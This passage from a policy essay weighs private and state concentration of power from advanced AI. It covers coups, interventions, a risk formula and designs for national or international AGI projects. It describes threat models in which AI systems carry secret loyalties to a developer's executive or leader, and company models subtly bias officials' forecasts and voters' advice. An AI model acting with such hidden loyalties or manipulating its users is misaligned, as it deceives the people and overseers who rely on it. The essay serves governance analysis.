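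The note nevertheless argues that this possibility makes a government-led project more desirable. It reasons that company boards were not designed to govern political power and that a chief executive with AGI could outwit or ignore the board, while democracies at least have practice at restraining leaders. The note also predicts that the government will eventually take over a leading private project, and warns that it might do so hastily and without its allies. It recommends that several democracies run the project together, so that the others could resist if one government became authoritarian. Its argument therefore gives little support to a project that answers only to the US president.

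Schneier and Sanders are more optimistic about American institutions. They argue that Congress could oversee a public laboratory more rigorously than investors have overseen OpenAI and Anthropic, citing the country's record in spaceflight and nuclear power. Their argument is strongest for the laboratory they have in mind, which would develop AI fairly slowly after a market crash. Congress would have more trouble overseeing a secret project that was racing China.

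### Fewer people who can refuse

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check on power by doing the work of people who might refuse.

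A few people could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of government could have military AI trained to obey him personally rather than follow lawful orders. A developer could sell the army AI systems that are secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, write propaganda and find flaws in other people's weapons. An official with a million copies of a brilliant AI strategist would need fewer human advisers, any of whom might warn the press.

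The threat extends beyond armies, because governments also need people to collect taxes, keep records and prosecute opponents, and a clerk can delay an order or leak it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator whose automated police and officials were completely loyal could put down uprisings without worrying that they would change sides. It adds that a group outside government could build an automated army from scratch. Hacking would also become more attractive, because an attacker might be able to use an automated force instead of destroying it.

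The same thing could happen inside an AI company, as Aschenbrenner fears, once AI has replaced most of the staff who might have exposed a plot. A state takeover would not help in this respect, because officials would inherit a workforce that does not object. It could increase the danger, because the state also has soldiers.

There are good reasons for doubt. The 80,000 Hours guide notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and expresses hope that armies will be cautious about autonomous weapons. But plotters would not need to control a whole army, since small forces have seized power before by persuading the rest to stay out of it. War or fierce competition could also lead generals to deploy AI before testing it properly.

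Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and to have auditors search the systems for secret loyalties. These measures are useful whether a company or the state owns the models. They work better if the auditors are independent, but independent auditors would be harder to find if every expert on frontier models worked for one project.

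### How a company could capture its overseers

Company leaders could also gain power through the public body that is supposed to control them, as they do in the Project Fortress scenario. The company Apex holds only three of the nine seats on the council, but it gets its way by supplying the AI systems that the other six members use to follow events.

The 80,000 Hours guide illustrates this with a scenario in which AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032. Apex wants to merge with another developer, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes to block the deal. The council's economic models then predict that blocking it would let China overtake the United States and wreck the economy, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Those models run on Apex's technology and favour Apex, but too subtly for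 less advanced AI to detect. Voters who ask their own AI advisers, usually older Apex or Paradox models, get persuasive arguments for the merger.

The state looked strong in law because the government had created the council and consolidated the industry under it, but judging by the results, a company controlled the government. Forecasts that treat private and state concentration of power as opposites can easily miss this outcome.

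Governments have already lost sight of what their own software was doing, even without a company deceiving them. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system that wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The scheme treated its calculations as correct, so recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. According to the paper, it also kept ministers from seeing the harm for much longer than human clerks would have. Ministers kept their formal authority, but they based their decisions on the information the system let through.

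Robodebt used crude arithmetic, and outsiders eventually stopped it. Recipients went to court, the government conceded in 2019 that one of its debts was unlawful, and a Royal Commission later investigated. The Project Fortress scenario is more frightening because the companies' AI also filters the news and advises the public, so outsiders would struggle to discover a problem. The scenario is also less likely, because the bias has to escape notice for years in thousands of decisions, and the council's other six members must never get a reliable second opinion. An independent developer could give them one if the government had not consolidated the industry.

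Officials already rely on companies for some of their information about frontier AI, such as Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5. The Cairo Review predicts that cloud providers such as Amazon will become "quasi-regulators" that share control over releases with developers and the government. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from a ban, but a future warning could come from a company that wants a competitor's model withdrawn.

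### Four forms of intervention

Most interventions would be much milder than a merger. Their effect on power depends mainly on whether they leave other institutions able to challenge officials.

Open rules apply the same published standard to every developer. A company can see in advance what the law requires and can sue if officials go beyond it, and voters can find out whether officials enforce the rules. But open rules may not stop a company that is far ahead unless they include the power to halt its work. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a model. It also wants Congress to require public disclosure, let companies challenge the restriction in court, and perhaps let Congress overrule it. Officials would then have a power almost as strong as the one they used in June, but others would have more ways to check it.

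Secret approval of individual models gives officials more discretion. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the decision about who may use frontier models is quietly moving out of open politics. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the public could read the June 2026 directive only because Bloomberg published it four days after Anthropic received it. If the reports about Gold Eagle are right, the White House has also gained control over who gets the best models "without legislation, without a regulatory agency", in the words of The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

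Giving officials discretion over approvals can concentrate power in private companies as well as in the state. If officials can delay one company's model and approve another's, companies have a reason to please them, and the company that does this best could gain an unearned lead. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* warns of this kind of favouritism under nationalization. A company can challenge a decision in court, but it may not want to if it needs approval for its next model.

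*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of decisions about frontier systems as a partial remedy for secrecy. Officials could classify an entry's content but not its existence. If the register showed that officials had delayed six models from one company and none from its main competitor, Congress would know what to ask about, even if it could not yet see the reasons.

The effect of an equity stake depends on its size and on who votes the shares. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* reports that the Trump administration acquired its existing stakes by using the Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act and by converting government loans. The administration could therefore buy in without asking Congress to vote on each company. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that once the government owns such stakes, the only fight left is over who uses the power and for what. NetChoice,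 which lobbies for technology companies, shares Schneier and Nathan Sanders's worry that a government shareholder would suppress competition.

A national project leaves the fewest independent institutions. Courts would still exist, but they act when somebody sues, and no independent frontier developer would be left with a reason to sue and the knowledge to win. Congress would control the budget at first, but it might lose much of that influence if the project earned its own money by selling AI services.

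The table compares the probable effects of each form of intervention. The entries are judgments because the United States has tried only secret approval and small stakes on a significant scale.

| | Open rules for all developers | Secret case-by-case approval | Equity stakes | National project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private concentration | Falls if officials can halt a developer's work | Falls for companies out of favour; may rise for favoured ones | Changes little under a small stake; falls if public directors can block plans | Falls sharply, unless company leaders run the project |
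| State concentration | Rises slightly | Rises with officials' discretion | Rises with the number of votes | Rises most |
| Courts | Strong, because judges can apply a published rule | Weaker, because companies may be afraid to sue | Strong on ownership; weak on informal pressure | Weak, because few outsiders could bring a case |
| Legislature | Writes the rules and can change them | Weak unless officials must report to it | Strong only if it sets the terms of the stake | Controls the budget, probably in secret hearings |
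| Several developers | Yes | Yes, but on unequal terms | Yes, though the state may favour its own companies | No |
| Public reporting | Yes, if the rules require it | Mostly leaks | Company accounts, but little about models | Only what the project chooses to release |

### A worked example of total risk

An intervention could make private concentration less likely and state concentration more likely, so the important question is what happens to the total. Let p be the chance that the government intervenes. Let a be the chance of private concentration if it does not intervene, and b the chance if it does. Let c and d be the same two chances for state concentration. If private and state concentration cannot both happen, the possibility of intervention changes the total risk by:

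p × [(b − a) + (d − c)]

All the numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the chance of intervention is 60 percent.

| | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Private concentration | a = 10% | b = 3% |
| State concentration | c = 4% | d = 9% |
| Total | 14% | 12% |

Intervention lowers the total by 2 percentage points when it happens, which is 60 percent of the time, so the overall risk falls by 1.2 points. If intervention instead raised the chance of state concentration, d, to 13 percent, the total with intervention would be 16 percent and the overall risk would rise by 1.2 points. Intervention has no net effect when d is 11 percent. An intervention that removes most of the risk from companies can therefore still do harm if it adds more risk from the state than it removes.

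A weaker measure could reduce overall risk more than a stronger one. Suppose open rules reduced private concentration only to 5 percent but raised state concentration only to 5 percent. The total would be 10 percent instead of 14, and the risk would fall by 2.4 points, twice as much as in the first example.

All four chances must describe the same worlds, the ones in which the government would in fact intervene. Using an average over all possible worlds is an easy mistake. Suppose the government intervenes in 60 percent of worlds, always after an alarming jump. Without intervention, the chance of private concentration is 10 percent in those worlds and 2 percent in the calmer ones, which averages to 6.8 percent. Someone who used that average for *a* would conclude that intervention raises the overall risk by 0.7 points, when it lowers it by 1.2. But if the most dangerous companies are the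 secretive ones that officials never notice, the average would be too high and would make intervention look more useful than it is.

The formula also has no obvious place for Project Fortress. It can be counted under either b or d, but it has to be counted exactly once. An analyst might leave it out of b because the government had taken charge, and out of d because no official had seized power. If intervention created a 3 percent chance of such an outcome, counting this omitted outcome would change the first example from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 0.6.

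Adding the two dangers also assumes that they are equally bad. In the first example, intervention cuts private concentration by 7 points and raises state concentration by 5, so it is harmful on balance if state concentration is more than 1.4 times as bad as private concentration. Some people might think state concentration is worse because a state already has an army and prisons, while others might think private concentration is worse because a company has no constitution or elections to return to.

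### Designs for a limited national project

If a government created a national project, it could try to limit the project's power from the start. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting it to training and safety-testing the underlying models. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could also stop the project from lobbying, buying advertisements, investing in the media or earning money without restriction. Another option is to keep several developers but require them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

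*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, deals mostly with the project's internal organization and takes no position on whether the government should create one. Under its proposal, Congress would set up a board of technical experts with legal power to veto a new training run or deny a model more freedom to act. Engineers and leaders could each call an emergency pause. Staff who thought a model was dangerous could file a formal dissent and remain anonymous by having someone else argue it. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, and auditors would examine how managers handled that risk.

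Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a way to send urgent warnings to the top, modelled on an American intelligence system called CRITIC. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a system would help a great deal if the danger came from a model, but much less if it came from the White House. She asks the project to plan for an internal power grab, but the warnings she describes go to the project's leaders, its auditors and risk team, and chosen officials in the executive branch. The project would also need to warn Congress, and perhaps a court, to guard against its own leaders.

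Other countries could provide a stronger check, because an American president cannot dismiss their leaders. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most things alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

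The proposal tries to back these votes with physical controls. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The proposal includes this encryption scheme only if it proves technically feasible. That condition may be hard to meet, because a computer needs usable weights to run a model, and the encryption would have to keep working inside a building that American soldiers could enter.

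The arrangement would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The proposal copies this from Intelsat, an international organization that began running communications satellites in the 1960s under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements in 1969, and those took effect in 1973. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat later faced competition from domestic and regional satellites and then from fibre-optic cables, and its members privatized it in 2001.

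Intelsat is an encouraging example of countries sharing a powerful technology and revising the terms later. But competition helped end Intelsat's dominance, and members of the AGI project would promise not to train frontier models elsewhere. A member that controlled AGI in 2045 might see no reason to negotiate.

Hadshar and Davidson raise the same objection to every design they have seen, asking what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. A company with competitors must sell access to its models or lose customers, but a project without competitors sells access only because a policy requires it, and its leaders could change that policy.

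A president could easily ignore a veto by the board of a national AI project, but he could not quickly replace Dutch chipmaking machines, a data centre in Japan or hundreds of researchers who had resigned. These last three are stronger checks because the project needs things that other people control. That need would shrink as AI learned to do the researchers' jobs, design new chips and run factories. Those people would therefore have the most influence before the project succeeded, and they would have to insist on its limits, and test whether its leaders obeyed them, while it still needed their help.
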